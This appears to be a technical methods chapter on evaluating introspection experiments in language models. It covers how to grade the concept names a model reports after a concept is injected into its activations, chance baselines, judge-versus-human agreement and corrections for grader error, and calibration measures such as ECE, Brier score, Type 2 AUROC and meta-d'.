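A localisation test could include the altered-prompt comparison. The experimenter would inject a thought into one of ten ordinary sentences, word another strangely, and ask the model which sentence contains the injected thought. A model that only detects anomalies in general would often choose the strange sentence. The share of trials on which the model chose the injected sentence instead would measure how well it distinguishes an injection from strange wording, and the question has no "yes" option for it to favour.

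## Grading the concept a model names

Concept names are harder to mark than yes-or-no answers or sentence numbers. If an experimenter injects "ocean" and the model reports a thought about water, the trial is a success under some published rules and a failure under others.

### One set of answers under six rules

Suppose that a model gives six different answers on trials with "ocean" injected. An experimenter could grade them in any of these ways:

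- Exact match accepts only the injected word.
- A synonym rule also accepts words from a list drawn up in advance, which here contains only "sea".
- A category rule accepts anything to do with water.
- Embedding similarity compares the lists of numbers that a separate model assigns to the two words, and gives more credit the more alike they are.
- A graded rubric gives full credit for the concept or a synonym, half for a close relative and none for anything else.
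- A judging model is a second language model that reads the answer and decides. This one has instructions to accept any association.

With invented similarity values, the results are:

| Reported | Exact | Synonym | Category | Similarity | Rubric | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ocean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| sea | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| waves | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 |
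| water | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 |
| calm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| apple | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 17% | 33% | 67% | 58% | 50% | 83% |

Exact match is clearly too strict when it rejects "sea" as an answer for "oceans". A lenient judge that accepts "calm" is too loose, because "calm" fits "peace" at least as well, and Lindsey's 50 concepts include both oceans and peace.

An experimenter can also turn similarity into a yes-or-no rule. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into models that accept both images and text, then asked each model to name the thought in one word. They counted a name as correct if its embedding was closer to the injected concept than to any of the other 149 concepts on their list. Under this rule, "water" could be a correct answer for "ocean" with one list but not with another that also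 included "river".

The grading method made little difference to Gemma-3-27B's success rate. On the same answers, the rate was 31.3% by exact match, 33.3% with a judging model and 34.7% by embedding. For Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the embedding rule gave 10% and the other two methods gave 6%, a difference of only two answers out of 50.

### How much credit a wrong name earns by chance

Under exact match, a random name rarely earns anything. Under a similarity rule it may earn a lot, because most pairs of common nouns are somewhat alike. To find the chance level, the experimenter can keep the names that the model gave, reassign them at random to the injected concepts, and grade the mismatched pairs by the same rule. The average over many such shuffles gives a baseline, and the chance-corrected score is

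$$\frac{\text{observed} - \text{shuffled}}{1 - \text{shuffled}}$$

This is 0 if the names have no connection with the injections and 1 if every name earns full credit. Under exact match, it is Cohen's kappa applied to the names. Two invented results for one model show how to read it:

| | Observed | Shuffled | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Similarity credit | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

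The first row supports a claim that the model names the injected concept itself more often than its response habits alone would produce. The second row means that the answers earned 23% of the credit available above chance, not that the model named 23% of the concepts. A model could get this score by naming 23% of concepts exactly and guessing blindly on the rest, or by always giving a loosely related word and never the right one.

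Exact answers contribute 0.12 of the 0.46, so the other 88% of answers average 0.39. Shuffled pairs that aren't exact matches average 0.29. The wrong names are therefore closer to the injected concepts than they would be by chance, which is evidence of partial information. This doesn't mean the model is twice as good at naming concepts as exact match suggests.

The partial information might be only a category, such as "an animal". To test this, the experimenter can shuffle names only among concepts of the same category and check whether any corrected credit remains. The shuffles also give a significance test. If 1% of them produce an average at least as high as the observed one, the one-sided p-value is about 0.01. With several trials per concept, the experimenter should shuffle all the trials for a concept together, because those trials aren't independent.

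Shuffling doesn't remove the vector's direct effect on the model's wording. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues scored Gemma's answers against unrelated concepts, the success rate was 0%, so habit can't explain the original 31.3% success rate. But an injected "dog" vector might make Gemma write "dog" without detecting the injection. To test this, the researchers ran the same injections with a prompt that asked for the main object in the image and the first word that came to mind. Gemma named the injected concept on only 3.3% of those trials.

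Qwen3-VL-8B had the opposite result. It reported an injection on 61% of trials but named the concept on 3.3%, compared with 8.7% when asked for the first word that came to mind. The comparison is imperfect because the first-word question may have a strong default answer that the vector has to overcome. Still, the gap for Gemma is large, and its 31.3% is the stricter score because a trial counted only if Gemma also reported an injection and did not list the concept as something it saw.

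### When the model says "apple"

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald tested two of the largest open models. Across layers, Qwen3-235B reported an injection on up to 53.9% of coherent trials, but its highest rate of correctly naming the concept was 13.9%. For Llama 3.1 405B, the highest rates were 31.7% for reporting an injection and 12.9% for correct naming.

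Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong names, 3,542 (74.8%) were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong name, at 21.3%. Excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong names were still more concrete than the injected concepts, and Llama's were more common words than the injected ones. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without reliable access to what it is, then name a typical word.

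The grading weakens one of their arguments. They say that the wrong guesses are unrelated to the injected concepts, and that a model with some access to the content would not make such guesses. But their judge, Claude 3 Haiku, was told to be "VERY lenient". It could accept "cold" for "snow", and could mark a guess wrong only if it had no semantic connection with the target. Near misses therefore counted as correct, so the wrong guesses were unrelated partly because of the grading rule. Comparing all the guesses with the injected concepts, using a shuffled baseline, would be a fairer test.

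Two of their other experiments are stronger evidence that detection and naming can vary separately. In one, they replaced the model's opening "Ok." with the name of the concept they were about to inject. At the layers where each effect was largest, this raised Qwen's correct naming by 17.7 points and its detection by 11.4. In the other, they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt. Detection barely changed, but with injections at layers 50 to 90, Qwen mentioned the concept much less often. For this experiment they searched the answers for the concept word because they found the judge too permissive.

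Their detection rates also warrant some caution because, at many layers, the models were about as likely to report an injection in another model, about which they had no evidence, as in themselves. Qwen did better on the question about itself at some layers, but even there the injections produced odd claims. At layer 30 and a strength of 6, Qwen said it could feel hands on 29% of trials, and on 16.3% of coherent trials it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. An earlier version of the paper treated the difference between a model's answers about itself and about another model as evidence of direct access. Lederman and Mahowald withdrew that interpretation after finding that a longer prompt about the model itself also made it report fewer injections.

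A model that always gives the same answer can score above zero without any access to the concept, and its score depends on the list. The 821 concepts don't include "apple", so a model that always says "apple" scores zero by exact match. A lenient judge might accept "apple" for "fruit", "lemon", "cherry" and "banana", which make up only 0.5% of the list. On a list of 50 concepts with ten fruits, the same model would score 20% under a rule that accepts any answer in the right category. It would also score 20% after shuffling, so its corrected score would be 0.

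This works only if the experimenter restricts the shuffle to trials on which the model gave a name. Suppose that a model detects 80% of fruit injections and 20% of other injections, and always says "apple". Over all the trials, its credit is 16% and the shuffled baseline is 6.4%, so its corrected score is 0.10. That score comes entirely from detecting fruit more often than other concepts. Among the trials with a name, half are fruit, so the observed and shuffled credit are both 50% and the corrected score is 0.

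A baseline from a different prompt can't replace one from the prompt used in the test. Without any injection, Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97% when told "Name a word" and 2.4% when told "Pick a random word". Llama gives "apple" only 0.01% on the first prompt, yet still favours it when naming the wrong concept after an injection.

The score can also depend on which part of the answer the experimenter grades. Qwen's wrong names appeared about 12 words into its answers, while correct ones came later, at about 43 words for injections at layer 35. Grading only the first concept named, or limiting answers to 20 words, would therefore miss some correct names.

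### Naming after a yes

Model A's joint score of 15% came from naming the right concept on 15 of its 40 hits, so its identification rate given detection is 37.5%. That rate covers only the trials on which the model answered yes, so it is not a pure measure of naming.

Those trials are unlikely to be typical. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues found that Gemma named the right concept on 46.9% of its hits for concepts it rarely detected, and on 66.1% for concepts it detected at least 90% of the time. Suppose Model A lowered its threshold, detected 40 more injections, all weaker, and named five of them correctly. Its identification rate given detection would fall from 37.5% to 25%, and its joint score would rise from 15% to 20%, but its ability to name any particular concept would not change.

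In forced identification, the experimenter fills in "yes" as the model's answer, so every injection trial is graded, not just those where the model says "yes" itself. But the injected vector is still active when the model names the concept, so a correct name may show only that the vector makes the word more likely.

Several results from Macar and colleagues suggest that forced identification measures something different from detection. Forced identification improves as the injection moves towards the last layers, whereas detection is best in the middle layers. When they reset the features behind Gemma's default "no" to the levels they have without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%, but forced identification fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%. The model could still name the concept on many trials where it would no longer have reported an injection.

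An experimenter could force an opening that doesn't mention injections, such as "The word is", to check how much of the forced score comes from steering. If the model names the concept just as often with this opening, the forced score isn't evidence that it recognised an injected thought.

### Information without the right name

A model's answers can depend on the injected concept even when the names are wrong. Mutual information measures this dependence, in bits:

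$$I = \sum_{i,j} P(i,j)\,\log_2 \frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}$$

Here $P(i,j)$ is the share of trials on which the experimenter injected concept $i$ and the model answered $j$. If the answers were independent of the injections, this share would equal $P(i)P(j)$, so every logarithm and the total would be zero. With nine equally frequent concepts, the maximum is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, which requires that each answer determine the injected concept.

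In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave their 32B Qwen model a numbered list of nine concepts and asked which one they had injected. Adding the document about introspection to the prompt raised the mutual information from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, a third of the maximum. A model that always identified whether the concept was in a group of four or a group of five, but guessed at random within the group, would score 0.99 bits. The rise is equivalent to reducing the remaining uncertainty from a choice among about six equally likely concepts to a choice among about four.

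The individual concepts show how uneven this information is:

| Injected concept | Probability of choosing it when injected | Average probability over all nine injections |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 99.7% | 43.0% |
| Truth | 95.6% | 32.1% |
| Love | 38.9% | 4.8% |
| Music | 11.8% | 6.3% |
| Fear | 10.2% | 1.6% |
| Death | 5.9% | 10.7% |
| Creativity | 4.2% | 1.2% |
| Cats | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Bread | 0.2% | 0.2% |

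The average probability of a correct choice is 30%, compared with 11% by chance, which gives a chance-corrected score of 0.21. Programming and truth account for almost three quarters of the correct choices and many of the wrong ones. The average would be very different for a list of programming and eight concepts like bread.

Mutual information can also be at its maximum when a model is consistently wrong. If a model always said "bread" for cats and "cats" for bread, and similarly swapped or rotated the names of the other seven concepts, it would score 3.17 bits without ever being right. A high value is therefore evidence that the answers carry information about the concept, but not that the model can name it.

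The experimenters calculated these figures from the probabilities of the digits at layer 62 of 64, after removing the "no injection" option. Mutual information dropped in the last layers, so 1.05 bits overstates how much could be learned from the model's actual answers. The highest value in the study, 1.66 bits, came from the best of 24 prompt combinations. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues note that mutual information was highest where detection was at chance. Mutual information is therefore weak evidence that the model recognised an injection.

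Counting written answers instead of averaging probabilities inflates the result when the sample is small. With nine concepts and 450 trials, a model that guesses evenly at random would still score about 0.1 bits. Shuffling the answers shows how large this error is.

### Checking the grader against people

The main risk with a judging model is that giving it the target concept can bias it toward the result the experimenter hopes to find. Lederman and Mahowald give their judges the target concept along with the answer, as do Macar and colleagues when grading naming. A judge given "ocean" may score a vague remark about depth as a match, or even as a report of an injection.

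Grading in two stages reduces this problem. First, the grader reads each answer without being told the target or whether there was an injection, and records the yes or no and any concept named. Second, the grader compares the named concept with a target, without being told whether the target is the real one. The experimenter should mix in mismatched targets, and give control trials a randomly chosen target so that they look the same as injection trials.

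People then need to label a sample of the same pairs, also blind. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues did this for 307 concept-answer pairs from six models. Agreement with the human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.92 for exact match, 0.93 and 0.95 for two judging models, and only 0.65 for the embedding rule. The embedding rule was more lenient, even though its overall rate for Gemma was close to the others. Graders with similar overall rates may therefore still disagree about individual answers.

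Evidence from other short-answer tasks is mixed:

| Task | Agreement between judge and people (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Quiz answers | 0.73 and 0.81 |
| Factual recall, four models | 0.82 to 0.88 |
| Correctness of a student policy assistant | 0.14 |

The quiz figures come from *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), where two human raters agreed at 0.92. The recall figures are for a GPT-5.6-Sol judge in *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026). In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), the GPT-5.4 judge gave an average score of 1.44 out of 2, while people gave 1.24. Grading a concept name resembles the quiz task because the grader compares a short answer with a key. Still, the low score in the last row is a good reason not to assume that a recent model will grade well.

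Running the judge twice can't replace this check. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes two small judges whose scores were highly repeatable but correlated only weakly with those of a human panel. Disagreement among human raters can also limit their agreement with a judge, so a study should report both kinds of agreement. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), another test of two local judges, nine human raters had an average correlation of 0.967, so unreliable human ratings are unlikely to explain a large gap between the judges and the raters.

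A judge may also treat models differently. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* notes that judges favour their own output, and that later work linked this to how familiar the text is. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, GPT-5.6-Sol gave itself a score 2.0 points above the human one, compared with 0.9 to 1.5 points for the other three models, a small difference in the expected direction. A judge's performance can also depend on whether a person or a model wrote the answer. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini passed a test of whether it could replace an expert when people wrote the solutions, but failed when language models wrote them.

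### Correcting a rate for grader error

Human labels also let an experimenter correct the final rate. Suppose that the grader accepts a share $q_1$ of the answers that people call correct and rejects a share $q_0$ of those they call wrong. If the true success rate is $\theta$, the grader will report

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1 - \theta)(1 - q_0)$$

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examines in detail:

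$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

The denominator is the grader's own difference score: its acceptance rate for correct answers minus its acceptance rate for wrong ones.

*Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tests models on legal questions, reports enough to calculate both quantities. Its judge accepted 85% of the answers that people marked correct and 3.2% of those they marked wrong. The judge was therefore stricter overall, marking 62% of answers correct compared with 72% for people. If it accepted 40% of the answers in another set, with the same error rates, the corrected estimate of the share that were correct would be 45%.

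Wrongly accepted answers matter much more when a model rarely names the right concept. Suppose a judge reports a joint score of 12%. If it accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, the corrected rate is 7.8%. If the 5% figure comes from 5 mistakes in 100 labelled wrong answers, its 95% interval runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%, so the corrected rate could be anywhere from 0.9% to 11%, even before allowing for error in the other figures. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a confidence interval that includes uncertainty from both the test answers and the human-labelled set. The labelled answers should also resemble those in the test, because almost any judge would look accurate on a sample full of flat denials.

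The correction has the same form as the one for partial credit. The two formulas are identical if the grader accepts every correct answer ($q_1 = 1$) and accepts wrong answers at the shuffled rate. Applying one correction after the other would subtract some wrongly accepted answers twice, because the shuffled pairs already include them.

Comparing models requires measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model. Suppose two models both name the right concept on 10% of trials, and the judge accepts 95% of correct answers from either. If it also accepts 2% of the first model's incorrect answers and 10% of the second's, perhaps because the second lists several possible concepts, their reported accuracy will be 11.3% and 18.5%.

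Fiedler found such differences when two judges graded answers to biology questions. With Mistral Large as the judge, the grader's difference score was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B, with an interval that included zero. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models gave a confidently negative difference when the true difference was positive. People therefore need to label answers from every model in the comparison.

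## Calibration and discrimination of stated confidence

Once a grader has marked each report right or wrong, an experimenter can also score the model's stated confidence. Confidence is well calibrated if reports given 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. It discriminates well if right reports get higher confidence than wrong ones. Confidence can be well calibrated without discriminating well, and vice versa.

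### Three scores for the same reports

Suppose two models, C and D, each give 100 reports and get 70 right. They are unrelated to the C and D of the injection-strength curves.

| | Stated confidence | Reports | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 70% | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| Model D | 95% | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Model D | 75% | 50 | 25 | 50% |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The experimenter sorts the reports into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap in each bin, and weights it by the number of reports there:

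$$\text{ECE} = \sum_j \frac{n_j}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_j - \text{conf}_j\bigr|$$

Model C has no gap, so its ECE is 0. Model D is off by 5 points on half its reports and 25 points on the other half, so its ECE is 0.15.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right report and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. If we group the reports by the exact confidence stated, the score splits into three terms:

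$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2 = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(p_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(a_k - \bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Here $a_k$ is the share of correct answers in group $k$, and $\bar a$ is the share of correct answers overall. Reliability is a squared calibration error, so lower values are better, despite the name. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between groups. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy and equals the Brier score of a model that always states its overall accuracy as its confidence.

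The Type 2 AUROC is the probability that a random right report has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. Model D has 70 right and 30 wrong reports, which make 2,100 pairs. The right report has higher confidence in 45 × 25 = 1,125 pairs, and 850 pairs are ties, so the AUROC is (1,125 + 425) / 2,100, or 0.74. Every pair for Model C is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5.

| | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Type 2 AUROC |
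|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| Model D | 0.15 | 0.0325 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.2025 | 0.74 |

Model D is more useful for deciding which reports to trust. Someone who acts only on its 95% reports will be right 90% of the time, whereas Model C's stated confidence gives them no reason to prefer one report to another. Model C is better for someone who takes the percentage literally, for example to calculate the expected loss from acting on a report, because its 70% reports are correct 70% of the time. Model D's 75% reports are correct only 50% of the time.

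Model D has a slightly better Brier score than Model C, but only because its overconfidence is mild. If its stated confidence levels had been 99% and 85% on the same reports, its Brier score would be 0.235, worse than Model C's, and its AUROC would still be 0.74.

Papers don't always distinguish calibration from discrimination. Liu and colleagues list AUROC with ECE and the Brier score among metrics by which a model may appear well calibrated, although AUROC doesn't measure calibration. Steyvers and Peters (2025) distinguish the two in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, where they call discrimination "metacognitive sensitivity." In their example, GPT-3.5's confidence on multiple-choice questions had an AUROC of 0.778 but was still too high.

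### What rescaling can repair

Model D's overconfidence is easy to correct. An experimenter who knows its record can replace every 95% with 90% and every 75% with 50%. This lowers the ECE to 0 and the Brier score to 0.17 on these reports. A fair test of the correction would need new reports, because the experimenter chose the new values to fit the old ones.

The AUROC stays at 0.74 because it depends only on which report in each pair has the higher confidence, and a strictly increasing function preserves both order and ties. Model C gives every report 70% confidence, so any such function gives them all the same new value and can't help identify the 30 wrong ones. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) leaves the models' verbal confidence uncalibrated because its main results are AUROCs, which such a function wouldn't change.

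Temperature scaling, a common correction, can change the order of answers by confidence, however. It divides a model's logits by a constant before converting them to probabilities, and Kumaran uses it to calibrate confidence from token probabilities on multiple-choice questions. Suppose the options have probabilities of 60%, 40% and almost nothing on one question, and 55%, 15%, 15% and 15% on another. Halving the temperature raises the leading answers to 69% and 82%, so the second question now has the higher confidence. With only two options, such as yes and no, the order stays the same.

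### Bins and averages

Model D's ECE would be 0.15 even if all its reports were in one bin, because it is overconfident at both levels. Wide bins hide errors in opposite directions. Suppose a model assigns 60% confidence to 50 reports, of which 40 are correct, and 80% to another 50, of which 30 are correct. With ten bins of equal width, both groups are off by 20 points and the ECE is 0.20. With two bins, both groups fall in the upper one, where confidence and accuracy both average 70%, and the ECE is 0. The AUROC is 0.38, so choosing the more confident reports would mean choosing the less accurate ones.

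Very narrow bins inflate the ECE of a well-calibrated model. If Model C were well calibrated but varied its numbers slightly around 70%, and each report had its own bin, the gap would be about 0.3 for every right report and 0.7 for every wrong one, giving an ECE of about 0.42. Even with ten reports in a bin, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.11 at this confidence level.

Ferrara uses equal-mass bins, which hold equal numbers of reports. When a model repeats the same few percentages, software may split identical values between bins, which can distort the ECE. If it splits Model C's 100 reports into ten bins in file order, and the file lists the correct reports first, the ECE is again 0.42. Keeping identical values in the same bin prevents this.

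In larger samples, the choice of ECE estimator may matter little. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) compared two kinds of confidence on question sets of 734 to 1,155 items. Switching between estimators shifted the difference between them by only 0.005 to 0.027, while changing the text before the answer shifted it by 0.287 on average.

A model's accuracy can't be inferred from its average confidence alone. Model D averages 85% and Model C 70%, yet both are right 70 times, and a model could average 85% and be right 20 times. Subtracting accuracy from average confidence gives the overall overconfidence, and the ECE is at least the absolute value of that difference. Ferrara's protocol rules out average confidence as a score.

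### Verbal confidence and token probabilities

Most research on confidence in language models concerns factual answers, which experimenters check against the world rather than against the model's internal states. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) argues that this work often conflates metacognition with evaluating the content of an answer. A model might give 95% confidence to "Canberra" as the capital of Australia because it knows some geography, and it could rate someone else's answer the same way. These studies can't show that a model has access to its internal states, but they compare ways of measuring confidence that an injection experiment could also use.

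Steyvers and Peters distinguish explicit confidence, which the model puts into words, from implicit confidence, which the experimenter reads from token probabilities. To get an explicit rating, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows the model a question with its earlier answer and offers ten confidence classes, from "No chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%). To measure implicit confidence, the experimenter can take the probability of the chosen answer, or use P(True), which means asking the model whether its answer is true and reading the probability of "true".

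The probability of the chosen answer has more than one definition, even for a multiple-choice question. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) uses both the raw probability of the chosen letter and its share of the total probability given to the answer letters. If a model gives 30% to A, 10% to the other letters together and 60% to words that aren't answers, its confidence in A is 30% by the first definition and 75% by the second. Neither gives the probability of the final answer if the model writes out its reasoning first.

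Steyvers and Peters report that token probabilities consistently distinguish correct from incorrect answers better than verbal confidence does. Kumaran's newer results show the same pattern. Across four models without extended reasoning and two question sets, the AUROC for correctness was 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities and 0.51 to 0.68 for verbal ratings.

Kim and Kang show that this ranking depends on where the experimenter reads the probability. They tested five open models on four sets of questions, keeping each answer, its verbal confidence and its grade fixed. They then calculated the probability of the same answer after different pieces of text:

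| Text before the answer | Average token confidence | ECE, token | AUROC, token | AUROC, verbal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bare question | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 | 0.702 |
| The prompt that produced the answer | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 | 0.702 |

Verbal confidence discriminates better in the first row and worse in the second, although the answers are identical. The two ECEs for token confidence are almost equal but come from opposite errors. After the bare question, token confidence was too low in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, and after the original prompt it was too high in all 20. ECE doesn't show the direction of the error, so a paper should also report whether the model was overconfident.

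Most of the shift came from changing the instruction. Asking only for a short guess, without mentioning confidence, moved the average AUROC from favouring verbal confidence to slightly favouring token confidence. This is probably because a model without this instruction might begin its answer with "The capital of Australia is", which makes "Canberra" an improbable first word however confident the model is. Token confidence therefore measures the choice of wording as well as the strength of the evidence. In an injection experiment, it is safest to measure token confidence after the exact prompt that produced the report.

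When Kim and Kang supplied an answer and asked only for the probability that it was correct, the models' verbal confidence barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones, and the models tended to favour their own wrong answers.

### Whether a token probability is a self-report

The probability of "Canberra" is part of how the model produces its answer. The model makes no claim about itself, so only the answer can be true or false. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) requires a causal connection between an internal state and the content of a self-report for introspection, and here there is no self-report. Lindsey's definition in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* also excludes a direct translation of a state into words, such as an impulse to say "love" that comes out as "love".

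Steyvers and Peters offer the best argument for counting token probabilities as evidence of metacognition. Rats wait longer for a reward when a decision is more likely to be right, and researchers treat the waiting time as a sign of confidence even though the rat makes no report. By analogy, a token probability can be good evidence that a model carries information about its own accuracy, although the experimenter, rather than the model, turns that information into a statement about confidence.

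P(True) is closer to a self-report because the model is answering a question about its own answer. In an injection experiment, the final-layer P(yes) is a report of detection but not of confidence. If P(yes) is 40% and the model answers "no", the other 60% is only an implicit confidence in that "no", because the model was not asked how likely its answer was to be right.

Verbal confidence also seems to reflect more than token probabilities. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that interventions at the last token of the prompt, where the model computes the probabilities for the first word of its answer, had no causal effect on the confidence it later stated. The representation that did affect stated confidence appeared after the answer. This is consistent with a separate evaluation of how well the answer suits the question, though such an evaluation can still be inaccurate.

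Kumaran's main result suggests that verbal confidence may track something other than accuracy. The models answered a question and rated their confidence, and only later were told that they could either show the answer to a user or say "I don't know". The ten-class rating predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, with AUROCs 0.05 to 0.26 higher. In most cases, token probabilities predicted the choice little or no better than they predicted correctness.

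This gap alone is weak evidence, as Kumaran recognises. If a model bases both its rating and its later choice on the same noisy estimate of accuracy, the rating will predict the choice better than it predicts correctness. He therefore removed the part of verbal confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the choice but was near chance for correctness, which is hard to explain if verbal confidence is only a noisy estimate of accuracy. Verbal ratings could then score poorly on the Type 2 AUROC, which measures only how well they predict correctness, and still be fairly good reports of how ready the model is to stand by its answers.

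*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) finds a similar split on forecasting questions. Confidence estimates from probes on the model's activations were well calibrated, but the model's stated probabilities were not, and the paper calls overconfidence "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report". Better discrimination by the probe on new questions would support that conclusion more strongly than better calibration does, because fitting a probe to known outcomes can itself correct the scale, as rescaling did for Model D.

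An experimenter can also ask for a decision instead of a percentage. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) asks models whether to keep or withdraw each answer, then subtracts the withdrawal rate on right answers from the rate on wrong ones. This is the difference score applied to Type 2 judgments. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged +39.4 points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro kept nearly everything and scored −1.0. The score requires enough errors for a comparison. DeepSeek R1 got every item right in four of the tasks and withdrew almost all of those answers, so there were no wrong answers to compare them with.

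### Confidence in reports about internal states

Far fewer studies score a model's confidence in a report about its own state. A numerical rating of a state doesn't express confidence in the report. *Don't Ask* asks models to rate how happy or focused they are from 0 to 9, and averages the digits weighted by their token probabilities, so 60% on "7" and 40% on "8" gives a rating of 7.4. No single rating is right or wrong, so ECE, the Brier score and the Type 2 AUROC don't apply. The experimenters instead compared the ratings with readings from probes for the same states. Even where the association was positive and significant, the probe reading from before the question explained only 2.0% of the variation in ratings on average, compared with 13.6% for the reading after it.

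Ferrara does score confidence in a report that can be wrong. The unvarying answer from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was "no", meaning that nothing had changed:

| | Reports | Right | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control trials | 96 | 96 | 85.8% |
| Intervention trials | 94 | 0 | 62.0% |

Since the answer was always "no", the Type 2 AUROC is 0.647, not 0.353, with a 95% interval from 0.577 to 0.719. The model's average confidence was 74% and its accuracy was 51%, so its ECE is at least 0.23. In an earlier validation run with six questions, the model had a Brier score of 0.36. It was right on half of those trials, and always stating 50% confidence would have scored 0.25.

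The overconfidence results partly from the design. If 90% of the trials had been controls and the model had behaved the same way, it would have been 90% accurate with an average confidence of about 83%. It would then have looked underconfident, even though its AUROC would have been the same. The calibration of reports about an intervention therefore means little unless we know what share of trials contained one, and a model can't be expected to adjust its confidence to that share without being told what it is.

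The AUROC also doesn't show that Qwen was monitoring the quality of its answers. Altering the activations might lower its confidence in anything it says, which the experimenter could test by asking a factual question under the same intervention. For a model that sometimes says yes, the experimenter can calculate the Type 2 AUROC separately for intervention trials and control trials, so that the intervention itself can't create the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. If the model tends to be surer of "no" than "yes", its score will be higher on control trials and lower on intervention trials, so the experimenter should report both. Neither score can be calculated for Qwen, because it was always right on control trials and always wrong on intervention trials.

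GLM-4-9B was the only other model of the eight with a Type 2 AUROC clearly above chance (0.587, with an interval from 0.522 to 0.651). But it reported a change on only 10 of 178 trials, so nearly the same objection applies to its confidence. Ferrara treats this result as suggestive because he picked the two highest scores of eight without correcting for multiple comparisons. He also computed his intervals by resampling individual reports, not matched pairs of trials, so they could be too narrow if reports on the same question resemble each other.

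## Computing meta-d' and metacognitive efficiency

A model's Type 2 AUROC can rise because the Type 1 question got easier, with no change in how well the model monitors itself. An ideal observer makes this easy to see. This imaginary observer bases its answer and its confidence on the same evidence, and is more confident the further the evidence lies from its threshold. If the evidence fits the equal-variance model and the threshold is at the midpoint, the observer gets these scores:

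| d′ | Answers right | Type 2 AUROC | Correlation of confidence with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 | 0.39 |

In the last column, confidence counts as high if the evidence is more than 0.75 standard deviations from the threshold. The observer makes full use of its evidence in every row, but both scores rise with d′. Fleming and Lau point out that right answers at a d′ of zero are lucky guesses, so nobody could tell them from wrong ones. If an experimenter finds a higher Type 2 AUROC at an injection strength of 4 than at 2, the reason may only be that strong injections are easier to detect.

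Applying the d′ formula to the Type 2 rates gives a result that still depends on where high confidence starts. The formula assumes two bell curves of equal width, but the threshold cuts through the evidence curves, so the evidence behind right and wrong answers doesn't follow bell curves. For an ideal observer with a d′ of 1.5, the formula gives 0.72 if high confidence starts 0.25 from the threshold and 1.06 if it starts 1.5 away.

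Maniscalco and Lau (2012) proposed meta-d′ in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings.

### The ideal observer's confidence rates

The calculation starts from a count of trials by injection, answer and confidence. Suppose that an invented Model F goes through 1,000 trials of each kind and rates its confidence as high or low:

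| | No, high | No, low | Yes, low | Yes, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection trials | 123 | 104 | 232 | 541 |
| Control trials | 541 | 232 | 104 | 123 |

Model F has 773 hits and 227 false alarms, so its d′ is 1.5 and its c is 0. It gave high confidence to 70% of its right answers and 54% of its wrong ones.

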